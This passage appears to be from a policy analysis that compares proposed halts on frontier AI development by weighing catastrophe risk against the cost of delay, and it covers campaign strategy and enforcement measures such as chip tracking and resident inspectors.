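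Carlsmith gives more weight to future generations and favours delay more. He puts an individual's yearly risk of death at about 0.75 per cent, and the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1 per cent. Even if safe superintelligence eliminated both risks, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the danger from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks safety research could easily achieve this for at least a few years.

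These yearly rates make it possible to add the cost of delay to the earlier formula:

net benefit = A × E × (S × R − c × D)

R is the risk of catastrophe without a halt, c is the loss from each year of delay, in percentage points, and D is the number of years of benefits lost. Suppose every halt lasts ten years, but narrower halts let weaker AI deliver some of the benefits. The values of D below are illustrative, and c is Carlsmith's figure for individual deaths, 0.75 points a year.

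| Halt | Years of benefits lost | Net benefit if the risk is 50% | Net benefit if the risk is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence-only ban | 2 | 0.71 points | 0.03 points |
| Compute cap | 7 | 0.89 points | −0.05 points |
| Capability pause | 4 | 0.65 points | 0.00 points |
| Frontier halt | 10 | 0.53 points | −0.04 points |

The compute cap ranks first when the estimated risk is 50 per cent and last when it is 5 per cent. The superintelligence-only ban is better than the cap if the estimate is below about 19 per cent, but below 3 per cent even the ban does more harm than good. People who agree on the chances of adoption and enforcement can therefore still want different halts because they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

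People can also agree about the danger but disagree about the downside of a halt. With Carlsmith's figure of 0.1 points a year for existential risk, the compute cap is better than the narrow ban if R is above 2.5 per cent. Bostrom's assumption of 40 remaining years implies about 2.5 points a year, which Carlsmith considers too high. With that figure, the cap is better only if R is above about 63 per cent.

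The assumption that every halt lasts ten years favours the Sanders–Casar ban, which is permanent. Weaker AI might cure many diseases, but the ban would forever rule out any benefits that only superintelligence could provide. Carlsmith thinks it would be a serious mistake never to build superintelligence. Someone who agrees might prefer a broad temporary halt to a narrow permanent one.

### Asking for the narrow ban first

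If a narrow ban like Miotti's passes, governments will gain experience of enforcing it and may extend it later. If an adopted ban had a one-in-four chance of being extended into a compute cap, its expected share of risk removed would rise from 0.015 to about 0.022, slightly more than a direct campaign for the cap would achieve. With a one-in-ten chance, the figure would be about 0.018, and the direct campaign would be better.

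The partial nuclear test ban reduced public pressure for a complete ban, so a narrow AI halt might not lead to a broader one. Campaigners could write a process for broadening the limits into the first law, for instance by requiring officials to review its scope every year, but companies would then have more reason to oppose the law from the start.

### Asking for the broad halt and settling for less

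Campaigners could instead ask for a frontier halt and accept a superintelligence-only ban if they failed. On the earlier figures, the frontier halt contributes an expected risk reduction of 0.0126. If the narrower ban still had a 10 per cent chance of adoption after that failure, it would add 0.98 × 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.0147, for a total of about 0.027. Even if the first campaign halved that chance to 5 per cent, the total would be about 0.020, compared with 0.015 from asking for the narrower ban alone.

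This calculation probably overstates the strategy's value, because it assumes that the failed campaign takes up no time and that legislators who reject a frontier halt will settle on a ban on superintelligence. The polls suggest that they would find mandatory safety standards an easier compromise. Allies who joined the campaign over jobs or electricity bills might also stop supporting the ban in return for help with those problems. Campaigners would need to decide in advance which parts of their proposal they could not give up.

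### Building the brakes first

Carlsmith calls a third approach "building the brakes". Governments would develop the ability to restrain AI now and use it later if stronger evidence showed they had to. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a similar proposal to Canadian legislators. According to the record on openparliament.ca, he called for an "off-switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional ability to make and enforce an agreement, and stressed that this would not shut down all AI development.

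The approach is attractive because people who disagree about breadth can support many of the same measures. Barnett argues that slowing or steering AI takes largely the same infrastructure as halting it, since a government has to monitor training in every case. He recommends tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and perhaps placing resident inspectors in AI companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants. Amodei has promised to let outside evaluators into Anthropic, where they would have a similar role, and he compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks.

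Building enforcement first would still affect the later choice of scope. Records of chips and training runs are most useful for a compute cap, and an inspector could not use them to determine whether a model was superintelligent. If they raised E from 0.6 to 0.8 for the cap but only from 0.3 to 0.35 for the narrow ban, the results would be 0.028 for the cap and 0.0175 for the ban. Supporters of a narrow ban would also need to invest in better tests of what models can do.

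The ability to halt AI development is useless if no one is willing to exercise it. A government might spend years tracking chips and then decide, when evidence of danger arrived, that stopping was too expensive. Meanwhile, companies could cite the monitoring as proof that the danger was under control. Legislators could guard against this by deciding beforehand what evidence would trigger a halt, but they would then have to settle part of the argument about scope that this approach was supposed to postpone.

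Carlsmith worries most that international restraint could concentrate power. Within a country, a regulator can approve aircraft without building any, and an AI regulator could work the same way. Rival countries have no neutral authority above them, so whoever enforces the halt may also control the most powerful AI. The surveillance needed to stop secret research on algorithms would itself be dangerous. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies and giving their powers an expiry date. An expiry date would make abuse less likely to last, but a government that wanted to resume the race could simply wait until the powers expired.
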